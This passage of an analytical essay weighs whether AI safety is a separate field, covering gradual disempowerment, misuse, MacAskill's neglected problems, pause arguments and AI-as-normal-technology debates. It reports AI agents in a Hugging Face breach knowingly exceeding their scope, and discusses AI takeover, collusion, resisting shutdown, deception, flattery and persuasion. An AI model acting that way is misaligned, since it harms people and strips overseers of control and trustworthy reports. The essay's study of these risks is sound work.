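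A forum commenter made a different objection, that gradual disempowerment seems to require AI loyal enough not to seize power but disloyal enough to drift away from human interests for decades. He expects a much faster resolution. Either the AI schemes and takes over, or its makers align it so well that its goals hardly ever differ from those of the people it serves. Even with well-aligned AI, he thought most people might not be safe, since it might serve very few of them.

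This objection addresses the worry that an AI will drift from what its operator wants, but competition can also push operators into outcomes none of them want. Two shipping companies might both prefer to keep human captains. If either can win the other's customers by replacing its captains with AI, both may do so, even though each company's AI carries out its instructions perfectly. To keep their captains, the owners would need an agreement with each other, which an obedient AI doesn't automatically provide.

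The process could also begin while people still have their jobs, so employment figures would not reveal it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at disempowerment in people's use of language models, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient, they will outcompete unaided workers even if their work reflects human values less well.

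### Knowledge that is dangerous in anyone's hands

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who worked on quantum computing and wrote a book about neural networks, worries about what AI will discover. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he argues that an entirely obedient superintelligence could do great damage if it worked for a dictator or a doomsday cult. He thinks the important question is how much power the system gives its user or itself.

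In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) uses this to argue for reconsidering alignment as a goal. He begins by claiming that a deep understanding of nature is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics contributed to semiconductors and modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see how people could have had only the benefits. A superintelligence would make discoveries of both kinds much faster. One of them might be what he calls a recipe for ruin, a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill most of humanity. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that such recipes exist, though nobody knows of one today.

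An aligned AI could refuse to give a cultist a recipe for ruin. Nielsen doubts that this protection would last, because armies, open-source groups and people who dislike censorship would build systems that refuse less. Safeguards are also easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents. Nielsen sees an asymmetry here, because the truth about nature gives developers a fixed standard, while what an AI should refuse depends on social agreement.

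In his view, alignment reliably makes AI easier to sell. He calls it "market-supplied safety", meaning safety that companies will pay for because their customers want it. His main example is RLHF, and Ngo's history of how RLHF led to ChatGPT supports him. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) explains where markets fail to supply enough safety. Airlines and bridge builders invest heavily in safety because everyone can see their failures. Markets do much worse when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on outsiders, as with pollution. Dangerous knowledge inside a model may go unnoticed for years and then harm people who never used the model. Companies therefore have a reason to fund the alignment work that speeds up AI, but little reason to fund the defences that everyone else will need.

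His model for those defences is fire safety, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014, including on better materials, building codes and alarms. He remarks that nobody deals with fire by putting guardrails on matches, but people did something similar in the nineteenth century when they introduced safety matches. These light only when struck on a special surface, whereas some earlier kinds could catch fire when rubbed against almost anything. Safety matches prevented many accidents but did nothing about arson. If alignment is like that, it is well worth having, but society would still need other defences against deliberate misuse.

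Nielsen would probably accept this. In a postscript to the 2025 essay, he says he is not against aligning AI, and compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. A swimmer with weak arms may need to strengthen them to reach the Olympics, but one who thinks about nothing else will end up a worse swimmer. He still believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

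That accusation holds only if recipes for ruin can be discovered, AI speeds up their discovery, and defences lag behind. Nielsen admits that belief in such recipes rests largely on intuition, and that physicists and chemists tend to have different intuitions from economists. The belief is also hard to test, because any recipe people can already describe didn't need a superintelligence to find it. Nielsen thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders, because society has to defend itself by changing its institutions, which change slowly. Faster AI would be less alarming if both sides gained equally.

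A reader of the 2025 essay replied that developers might align an AI to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. People have often seen such dangers early. Physicists conceived of the nuclear chain reaction before they knew about fission, and biologists have already warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. A superintelligence should be able to foresee such dangers too. But a cautious AI would protect the world only if the other AIs were also cautious, and Nielsen expects different groups to build different AIs. The proposal also requires more than obedience, since the AI would sometimes have to refuse its operator.

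The reader's other counterargument was that a rogue AI could kill everyone without any recipe for ruin. If companies put AI in charge of ordinary robots and much of the world's infrastructure, the systems could one day collude to deprive people of what they need to live. Nielsen treats a rogue superintelligence as a special case of his wider worry, with the AI itself as the recipe. The reader anticipated this reply and thought it stretched the idea, because the vulnerable world hypothesis is usually about things that people can make with few resources. This objection seems right. Fire codes and screening of biological laboratories help stop people from misusing dangerous knowledge, but they would do little against AI systems that already run the power stations and act against their operators.

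Another commenter accepted that whether superintelligence is dangerous doesn't fundamentally depend on whether people can control it, but thought that what they should do about it does. If they can control it, they should concentrate on agreements between companies and countries, but if they can't, they may have to stop building it. Even someone who shares Nielsen's priorities therefore needs to know how well alignment is going.

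### A longer list of problems

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, wants that movement to take on the whole transition to a world with AGI. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he proposes that it give more attention to problems including human coups carried out with AI, AI-driven persuasion, preserving democracy, AI welfare and rights, gradual disempowerment and space governance. He refers readers to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, for the basic case that some of these matter. He says much of the work "isn't naturally covered by AI safety and biosecurity".

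He keeps AI safety and biosecurity on his list and wants to add other work to them. He thinks the other problems of AGI, taken together, are at least as important as technical alignment and biological risk. He also thinks an extra person would generally do more good on one of the neglected problems than in technical safety. This can be true even if alignment is the most important problem, because many more people already work on it, and it doesn't imply that those people should stop.

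He supports the claim of neglect by comparing careers. Some employers pay new technical safety researchers around $1 million a year, including shares, and fellowships train people for the work. Most of the other problems have almost no such training, and public campaigning pays much less and attracts more abuse. But few organisations yet exist to employ people to work on these problems. He compares their position to that of AI takeover around 2014. He also grants that his argument will look weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely.

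One way to test MacAskill's list is to ask what would happen to each problem if every AI obeyed its operator. The answers below are inferences from the descriptions of the problems, and MacAskill does not give them himself.

| Problem | If every AI obeyed its operator |
|---|---|
| An AI takes over against everyone's wishes | It would not happen |
| People use AI to seize power | It might become easier, since the plotters could rely on their machines |
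| AI persuades people of falsehoods | It would continue wherever an operator wanted it |
| Gradual disempowerment | It could continue through competition between operators |
| AI systems suffer or have rights that people ignore | It would remain, and obedience might itself be part of the wrong |
| Countries or companies fight over resources in space | It would remain, because their AIs would obey different masters |

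If AI did what its operators wanted, takeover is the only problem in the table that would disappear. The fourth premise therefore looks true if even a few of the remaining problems are serious. But the table doesn't measure how serious they are. Someone who gives takeover a 50 per cent chance and everything else 1 per cent could agree with every row and still work only on alignment.

Whether these problems lie outside AI safety depends partly on how one defines the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would include persuasion and violent coups, since both are harms from AI. AI existential safety would include the worst forms of gradual disempowerment. MacAskill is describing the work that people in AI safety normally do, and he may well be right even if the field's definition covers more.

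### Letting the AI solve the rest

Enthusiasts for alignment can accept the whole list and still argue that alignment comes first, because aligned AI would make all the other problems easier to solve. An aligned superintelligence could presumably write good constitutions, invent defences against new diseases and settle questions about AI welfare far faster than people could. One reader of Nielsen's essay argued that defensive technologies only buy time, whereas an aligned superintelligence could offer a lasting solution because it could be more reliable than any human institution.

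Another reader replied that such an AI would have to replace existing institutions, which would oppose it. He expected a superintelligence to serve a government or a company instead of humanity as a whole. Someone suggested limiting the AI to giving advice or preventing existential disasters. That would leave governments in place, but they would have to decide whether to believe the advice.

Wei Dai raised the question of trust in an exchange with MacAskill. He began by arguing that people probably can't reduce at least one of the dangers on MacAskill's list to an acceptable level without pausing AI development, perhaps for several decades. In his view, protecting AI welfare may require understanding consciousness, and AGI may naturally favour the concentration of power. Defending people against AI manipulation may require metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works and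 when to trust it. Dai also feared that a new movement would become attached to its own solutions and make it harder to build support for a pause.

MacAskill favours slowing AI down, but he objected to asking whether people can solve a problem completely, and prefers to ask how much good each extra effort does. He suggested that the value of extra time grows at most as fast as its logarithm. If it grows logarithmically, every doubling is worth the same, so going from six months to a year is worth as much as going from ten years to twenty, and is much easier to achieve. He thinks the early months may be worth even more than that. If so, work on these problems and a short delay could achieve a lot, even if nobody agrees to a pause of decades.

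Dai replied that success may require solving several problems at once, which would change the shape of the curve. He compared the formula f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10), which can be read as the chance of solving one problem with a pause of x years, with its fourth power, the chance of solving four independent problems of equal difficulty.

| Years of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
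|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% |
| 20 | 87.5% | 59% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% |

The second decade adds half as much as the first to the chance of solving any single problem, but slightly more than the first to the chance of solving all four, about 27 percentage points against 25. The formula is only an illustration, and the result depends on the assumption that even one unsolved problem would spoil the future. If each solved problem is worth something by itself, MacAskill's way of counting is better. The disagreement about pausing is therefore partly about how bad a partial success would be.

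MacAskill also proposed doing the tedious engineering that would let AI make progress on these problems months sooner, and arranging for the most important decision-makers to listen to the results. Dai thought this could backfire, and asked, "What if the leaders can't or shouldn't trust the AI results?" At present, people can assess progress in philosophy only by their own judgement, and it may be easier for an AI to impress them than to be right. He said that researchers who use language models to grade other models during training constantly run into a similar problem.

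The difficulty is worse for subjects where an AI's answers are hard to check. Mathematicians can check an AI's proof of a theorem, and doctors can run a trial of a vaccine it designs. But if it tells a president that a new constitution will keep power in human hands for a thousand years, he can't wait that long to see whether it's right. He could ask a second AI, but it might have the same faults. Dai also wondered whether AI systems would tell different people different things, and what Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, would tell Musk about philosophy.

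Some people would let the AI decide anyway. Another participant in the exchange described this position, among others, without clearly adopting it. On this view, political leaders already make poor decisions, the issues are about to become more complicated, and an AI at least as good as the best human philosophers would be an improvement on the people in charge. The comparison with real leaders is fair, but somebody would still have to establish that the AI is that good on questions unlike those it has answered before, and persuade the leaders to give way.

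The same participant asked Dai what he would do if there were no pause. Dai said he would value good strategic advice from AI, perhaps even more than philosophical help, and would start by asking the AI what questions he should be asking. He thought a strategically competent AI could also help get its advice to the people who needed it. But he would still have to work out how far to trust its answers.

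Even if AI did what its operators wanted, it could be perfectly honest without anyone being able to tell. Krueger calls this the problem of assurance. A president who lets an AI redesign the constitution needs far more assurance than a customer who lets one book a hotel. So the more of the transition people hand over to AI, the more they need technical AI safety, the field that some argue dissolves into that transition.

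### Not enough, and not separate

Nielsen, MacAskill, and Kulveit and colleagues all argue that alignment is not enough, because danger would remain even after somebody had solved it. A reader could easily think they had also shown that alignment is not a separate problem, but that is a different claim, about what solving alignment involves.

If, to use invented numbers again, disobedient AI had a 10 per cent chance of ruining the future and everything else had a 30 per cent chance, alignment would not be enough. If the figures were reversed, alignment would be the larger part of the job. An alignment researcher would do the same work in both cases. She would train models, inspect them and try to find out whether they would behave differently if nobody were watching. The size of the remaining danger affects how many people should join her, but not whether a political scientist could do her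 work.

The assumption behind all these arguments seems to favour those who defend AI safety as a separate field. Asking what would go wrong if every AI obeyed means imagining that alignment has succeeded while politics has not. We can therefore think of the two separately, though they might still be inseparable in practice. One can imagine a country with high employment and high inflation, but economists study the two together because each affects the other.

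To show that alignment is inseparable from the political questions in practice, a critic would have to argue that nobody could make an AI obey anyone without settling those questions first, or that settling them would also produce obedient AI. The arguments about the transition include neither claim, and some of their remedies require technical work. To make coups harder, for example, MacAskill suggests agreements that AI should follow the law, and audits of models for backdoors, which are hidden ways of making a model serve someone other than its apparent operator. A parliament can require such audits, but auditors need technical methods for finding backdoors.

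Kulveit and colleagues come closest to removing the distinction between AI safety and the wider AI transition. They say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, and they call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep human values and influence in a whole civilisation of people and machines. They expect this to need new ideas beyond both technical alignment and the design of human institutions, perhaps borrowed from ecology and economics. If they are right, the transition needs this field, which hardly exists yet, as well as AI safety.

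## Whether the problem can be solved once and for all

The fifth premise of the argument for dissolving the field is that the work of AI safety will never be finished. On this view, safety is a condition that people have to maintain, like peace or public health, and hoping to solve it is a category mistake. Critics of the field use this premise to argue that safety, as permanent upkeep, is ordinary work for governments, courts and inspectors rather than for researchers, who look for solutions.

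### Marriages, thermostats and dictators

A category mistake is an error about what kind of thing something is. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the example of a visitor who sees a university's colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares the hope of solving alignment to waiting for a single paper on how to achieve permanent marital bliss. Couples renegotiate a marriage as they change, parents keep adjusting to their children, and central banks keep intervening because no country has made its economy immune to recessions.

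The comparison depends partly on the claim that there is no single "we" whose wishes an AI could follow. Users, shareholders, voters and developers want different things, and their wishes change. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) therefore suggests asking the affected people again from time to time, perhaps by voting, and updating the models to match. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that AI may itself change what people want. If years of living with AI assistants make people more willing to let machines decide things, conduct that an AI's users would have rejected in 2026 could count as aligned in 2040.

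This is a good argument that people will never finish choosing goals for AI systems. It has less bearing on whether engineers can learn to make the systems pursue the goals people have chosen. Whether an engineering method works doesn't depend on people agreeing about the goals.

Großmann thinks the steering will never be finished either. He cites proofs that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property, and that checking can be impractically hard even for simpler neural networks. He acknowledges that these results concern the worst case. Nobody can write a program that tells whether any given program will eventually stop, but a beginner can easily write a program that certainly stops. Developers also choose what to build, although at present they choose large models that nobody knows how to verify. His point about scale is harder to answer. A model that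 fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the failures do.

A reader of the forum post asked why an automated system that was generally good at managing, maintaining and negotiating wouldn't count as the solution. Heating a house is never finished, for example, but the thermostat solved the problem of keeping it warm. So "solving alignment" can be a coherent aim even if the upkeep never ends. It may still be a bad aim, though. The reader thought that the AI, unlike a thermostat, would have to "win" against other systems, including humans, and granted that many people advise against building one.

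Borretti (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche*, attacks the aim of solving the problem once and for all. He says that many people who build AI or work on its safety share a vision in which we figure out alignment and build a superintelligence, which then takes over the world for our benefit. He calls alignment a thought-terminating cliché, meaning a stock phrase that ends a discussion without settling anything. If someone asks what will happen to democracy when the state no longer needs human labour, a person who holds this vision answers that an aligned AI would look after people, so any bad outcome would show that the AI wasn't really aligned. Borretti compares this to promising that the right dictator would solve politics for ever, because he would choose the right successor, who would do the same.

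The dictator's promise fails even if the first dictator is perfect. If each ruler has a 99 per cent chance of choosing a good successor, the chance that fifty in a row do so is about 60 per cent. A chain of AI systems that design their own successors would have the same weakness unless somebody could notice a flawed system and repair it.

Borretti's charge is fair against anyone who defines alignment as whatever makes the future go well, but some definitions are much narrower. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Carlsmith counts the problem as solved once people have built superintelligent agents and can safely get the main benefits of their abilities without losing control. He worries about conduct such as resisting shutdown, lying about safety and seeking unauthorised resources. A superintelligence that served a tyrant faithfully could meet this definition,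 so nobody can use it to dismiss a question about democracy. Carlsmith also does not require permanent safety, and he thinks people who discuss alignment have tried too hard to "solve the whole future" in advance.

### Casper's case for a struggle without end

People in AI safety constantly ask one another, "What are your timelines?" Casper thinks this question assumes a critical moment when humanity either secures its future or loses it, and he expects a long series of developments instead. If AI transforms the world and people survive, either one coalition will monopolise the technology or it will spread. He thinks a monopoly is unlikely, since no country dominated the world with nuclear weapons in the 1940s. Once the technology has spread, some of the leading developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.

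Nuclear weapons are also Casper's main analogy. He thinks engineers have virtually solved "nuclear alignment", because reactors reliably make energy and bombs reliably destroy cities when their users want them to. The world is still in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons, and he thinks alignment would likewise not be enough to make AI safe. He suspects that companies like to talk about alignment because it presents the AI as the danger and the companies as able to deal with it. He wants the field to prioritize building governments' ability to oversee AI, making developers more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

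Casper went further in a 2026 interview with Shapira, saying that society should treat AI much as it treats crime, which nobody expects to abolish. His example was image generators. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with strong safeguards, and he has never found a community that regularly used it to make sexual images of people without their consent. That August, Stable Diffusion appeared, a comparable model that anyone could download, trained on data that included a lot of pornography. Such images are now very easy to make, so OpenAI's care did little overall. The example is convincing for harms that a single careless developer is enough to cause. But however badly these images hurt their victims, society can still pass laws and prosecute people afterwards, and that may not be true of every failure.

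Casper also told Shapira that he would probably press a button to halt research on making superintelligent systems do what their creators want. One of his reasons is the Jevons paradox. When engines need less coal per mile, people may run so many more of them that they burn more coal overall. Similarly, if alignment makes each AI system less risky, companies may deploy so many more systems, or such powerful ones, that the total risk rises. This is possible, but it depends on the quantities. If research cuts the risk from each system by nine tenths, companies would have to deploy more than ten times as many similar systems before the total risk went up.

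### Two claims in one essay

The alignment researcher who asked whom Casper was arguing against also objected that institutions can't replace technical work. Without that work, the researcher wrote, more and more people would get a profitable recipe for making powerful AI that doesn't care whether humans live or die. Casper replied that better alignment probably isn't necessary, because it's more likely than not that people are already good enough at it. The researcher answered that Casper should have written two posts, one arguing that alignment is easy and another arguing that governance is in trouble.

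That seems right, because the nuclear analogy describes what remains after engineers have solved the technical problem, so it can't show that AI developers have solved theirs. As evidence that they have, Casper told Shapira that the worst public failures of 2025 were elementary. A version of ChatGPT flattered its users to a dangerous degree, and Grok praised Hitler and later edited photographs to undress people. Casper says researchers knew enough by the end of 2023 to prevent all of these.

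The breach at Hugging Face is harder to fit into this account. Großmann quotes one of the agents, which recognised that the attack was outside its intended scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Casper could blame the weak sandbox, but alignment research is supposed to prevent agents from knowingly crossing a limit.

The researcher also compared alignment to the equipment and procedures of BSL-4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous germs, and argued that better precautions were worth inventing even though some laboratories take too few. Different people can improve the equipment, persuade laboratories to use it and argue that some experiments shouldn't happen. Casper said he was glad such equipment exists, but that he was addressing the leading companies and their allies, who he thinks give alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies.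 That is a claim about how to divide effort, and it is much easier to defend than the claim that a technical solution is unnecessary.

Another commenter under Casper's essay rejected the word "neverending". The commenter argued that if people manage to control or align powerful AI, the prospects for institutions change completely, because greater intelligence can solve most coordination problems. The challenge would then last a few decades at most, and our successors, whether AI systems or enhanced humans, would have different problems. Casper thought this kind of view relied on a small regime taking over, but the commenter denied that it did.

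The commenter's argument has some merit. Two governments with brilliant and honest advisers would find it easier to draft a treaty and to check that both were keeping it. But if both want the whole of the same province, cleverer advisers won't change that, and may help one of them take it. Alignment probably helps institutions that fail through ignorance or expense more than those that fail because people's aims conflict. Even so, someone who cares mainly about institutions has a strong reason to want the technical work to succeed.

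### When one failure ends the upkeep

Shapira thought the deepest disagreement was about whether people could correct their mistakes with AI and try again. Casper expects that they mostly could, while Shapira expects that a mistake with superintelligence would leave no further chance.

One error can end a long project, even one that has been corrected many times. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of Viking 1, a probe that worked on the surface of Mars for six years. Its engineers couldn't visit it, so they had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help the failing battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The probe could no longer receive instructions, including the one that would have fixed the mistake. An AI that resists correction would be a similar failure,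 because people would lose their means of fixing it, but unlike the antenna, the AI would be actively trying to prevent the repair.

Having to succeed on the first critical try doesn't mean that people must get everything right without practice. A comment under the same essay quotes Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky confuses this requirement with being unable to learn from experiments beforehand. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* likewise points out that the moon landing worked because engineers had learned enough in safer conditions. It also suggests trying to avoid a first critical try by making sure that no single AI can ever overpower everyone else. If the first try does happen and succeeds, a more powerful AI may bring another. Safety could therefore need endless upkeep even after a first success, and that upkeep may be impossible without the first success. Carlsmith values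 a first success mainly because it would give people safe, superintelligent help with whatever comes next, including advice not to build anything stronger.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who says that a failure would be final must explain why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed. For Viking 1 the explanation is short, because the antenna was the only route. For AI it depends on arguments that a misaligned system could take over and keep people from regaining control.

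Managing AI risk indefinitely is less reassuring than it sounds if some failures are irreversible. If institutions hold the chance of an irreversible disaster at 1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century without one and almost no chance of getting through a thousand years. If they instead halve that annual risk every decade, the chance of never having the disaster is about 82 per cent. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out a more pessimistic version of this argument by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more. Yampolskiy and Casper agree that nobody can make AI safe once and for all, but Yampolskiy sees this as a reason for despair because he thinks there are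 no second chances.

Casper told Shapira that he expects the yearly risk to be higher while people are getting used to the technology, and lower afterwards if they survive. So he isn't committed to the gloomier calculation. But this also means that some years matter more than others, as people who ask about timelines believe. He disagrees with them about how high the risk will rise in those years.

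### Smallpox, aircraft and the bomb

Smallpox is the best example of a danger that people ended. The last natural case was in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The virus had no animal host, its victims were easy to recognise, and it never became resistant to the vaccine. Even so, a laboratory in Birmingham was the apparent source of a fatal infection in 1978, and one laboratory in America and one in Russia still keep the virus. AI would resemble smallpox only if governments could stop everyone from building the dangerous kinds, which would need permanent inspection, or if one technical solution worked for every later system, which Carlsmith doesn't claim.

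Aviation safety work never ends, because designs, crews and airports keep changing. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, regulators grounded the model and investigators found the causes. This approach works because a crash is obvious and society survives it and can fix what went wrong. Flattering chatbots and biased hiring tools are problems of this kind, at least when somebody notices them. If all AI failures stay small enough to survive and visible enough to study, Casper's programme of accountability and repair, which includes technical research, is about right.

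Nuclear deterrence also needs constant upkeep, but one failure could leave nobody able to resume it. AI resembles nuclear deterrence if AI systems reliably obey their operators and rival governments can use them to destroy one another, roughly the world Casper describes. If AI may also act against its operators, a closer comparison would be a missile that can decide to launch itself. Even bombs that can't make decisions took a lot of technical work to make dependable. In 1961 an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina, and a later official review concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe. Treaties and telephone lines between governments reduce the danger of war, but they would not have made that switch work.

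None of the three comparisons gives much support to the conclusion that AI safety is not a separate field. The smallpox campaign finished its work, and its staff moved on to other diseases. Work on aviation safety has never finished, and the field still has its own investigators, regulators and engineers. If AI safety can't be solved once and for all, people will need specialists in it for longer.

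## Views on which the dangers of AI are familiar ones

The sixth premise of the argument for dissolving the field is roughly that other people already know how to handle the dangers of AI, which would leave specialists in AI safety with little to do. Several writers support this premise by comparing AI to something known. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to electricity, and the economist Robin Hanson compares it to our descendants. The engineer Eric Drexler expects a large collection of services, and the physicist David Deutsch thinks a real AGI would be a person. Safety work would belong to regulators and engineers if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, to courts and insurers if Hanson is, to the designers of services if Drexler is, and to parents and teachers if Deutsch is.

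### A technology like electricity

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing an AI method from building products with it and from getting people to use those products. Invention can be fast, but they think most benefits and risks come from use, and organisations change slowly. Electric dynamos did little for productivity for nearly forty years, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around the production line. AI spreads especially slowly where errors can do serious harm. A tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis looked accurate in tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant that somebody already suspected the infection.

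In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI with methods engineers already use. An AI gets access only to what its task requires, a monitor watches for unusual behaviour, and a circuit breaker stops the system when it crosses a set limit. They also argue that nobody will give an important job to an AI that hasn't performed reliably in smaller ones. For example, a robot that steals when it is sent to buy paperclips would never be put in charge of a factory. They call deception by AI "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Their optimism depends on their view that there is no useful sense in which an AI could be more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

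For policy, they recommend resilience (preparing society to cope with failures and attacks) over nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands). *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 piece in their newsletter, develops the argument of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Controls on nuclear weapons have been enormously expensive, and they worked partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. The main techniques for building AI are well known, and rival states can match the leading models within months, so similar controls on AI would keep weakening.

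Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that the core of their thesis is a picture of how AI and society affect each other, and call it "a very weak claim". Most people would accept that laws, habits and organisations limit the effects of AI's capabilities. But a claim that weak can't show that AI safety needs no field of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor also have to be right that these limits will slow AI down enough, and that people will be able to control future AI systems with ordinary tools.

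### Whether AI has to wait for hospitals

Scott Alexander and his co-authors reply in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that a hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can ask a chatbot about a patient today, and one study found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. They conclude that the boldest users set the speed of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor have looked only at the most careful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor had noted that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The 76 per cent and the low share of hours can both be right, because the first is a proportion of doctors and the second a proportion of working time, though neither measures how much the answers mattered.

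A more serious disagreement is about who has to adopt AI before it becomes dangerous. Alexander and his co-authors care most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armies. A company can use its models to do AI research without waiting for anyone to rebuild a factory. They expect AI to start improving itself in this way within two to ten years, and to become so capable that ordinary controls fail. They compare alignment to vetting employees at the CIA, where good passwords keep out common criminals but the agency also has to worry about whether its own employees are Russian spies.

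The two camps agree on more than this exchange suggests. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), a joint statement by members of both camps, says that AI will mostly behave as a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that it will keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029. So they disagree mainly about whether strong AGI is coming soon and what would happen then, which the history of electricity can't settle.

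Slow adoption also protects people only from harms that require adoption. The newsletter piece accepts this about misuse, because an attacker can hurt people without first reorganising a company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to be adopted by customers either. In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor responded to such incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They say known methods would have prevented the breach, but that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, and they call for research on how to control more capable ones.

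In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) described alignment as one part of a broad set of defences, and resilience as the most neglected part. So on their view, safety work remains a branch of engineering and policy with open research questions. Their original essay said that keeping control would not require technical breakthroughs, which is compatible with calling for research. But it is now harder to cite them as support for the claim that no technical problem remains.

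### Predicting elections

The 2025 essay made two testable predictions. One was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Narayanan and Kapoor think that chance decides much of what happens in the world and that good forecasters are already close to the best anyone could do.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, illustrates their point. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose the favourite in each of many elections has a 60 per cent chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 60 per cent every time and averages 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50 per cent averages 0.25, as does a slightly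 overconfident forecaster who always says 70 per cent. On questions like these, even a superintelligence could expect to score only 0.01 better than someone who knows nothing.

Alexander and his co-authors accept that such limits exist but see no reason to think people have reached them. Someone writing in 1980 would have named professional pundits as the best possible forecasters. Then Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", who did much better, and Metaculus, a forecasting site, found better ways to combine many people's guesses. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as well as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

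On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. This result doesn't quite test the prediction, because the questions covered many kinds of event besides geopolitics, including whether an American state would restrict data centres. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, each Cup also has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a good deal. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that recent tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict contests between people and machines.

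Stricter comparisons give less dramatic results. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, which cover January to April 2026, professional forecasters still beat the bots. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best AIs had probably matched superforecasters on its benchmark. But Lightning Rod, an AI forecasting company, notes in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that the benchmark's organisers last surveyed their human panel in 2024, on a different set of questions.

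Betting markets might provide a better test, because their prices combine the judgement of many people who can use any tools they like. But one person's winnings are weak evidence, because newspapers pick out winners and rarely write about people who lost their stake. For example, Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which amounts to doubling his money nearly sixteen times.

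By the autumn of 2026 the prediction looked less likely to be right than when Narayanan and Kapoor made it, but it was not clearly false. AI had caught up with trained people, and nobody had shown that it was meaningfully better than teams of them with tools. If people are near the limit, AI should match them and then improve little, so results from the next year or two will be more informative than the Cup. *AI and Its Consequences* proposed a deadline of the end of November 2026 and gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans by then. That is an easier test for AI than the original prediction, because the humans work without AI assistance.

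AI also seems weaker at conditional forecasts, the kind governments most need. These predict what will follow if something else happens, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts thought AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at these.

Even a clear result might be only weak evidence about the view of AI as normal technology as a whole. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that there is little room to forecast better than people do, and expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at it. But it treats forecasting as an exception, and holds that in most fields people are far from the best possible performance, as they turned out to be at chess.

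### Persuading people for a pound

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and AISI, is the best test of AI persuasion so far. It had AIs and people argue by text for positions on British policy, and measured how far each conversation moved the other person's opinion on a 0 to 100 scale. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

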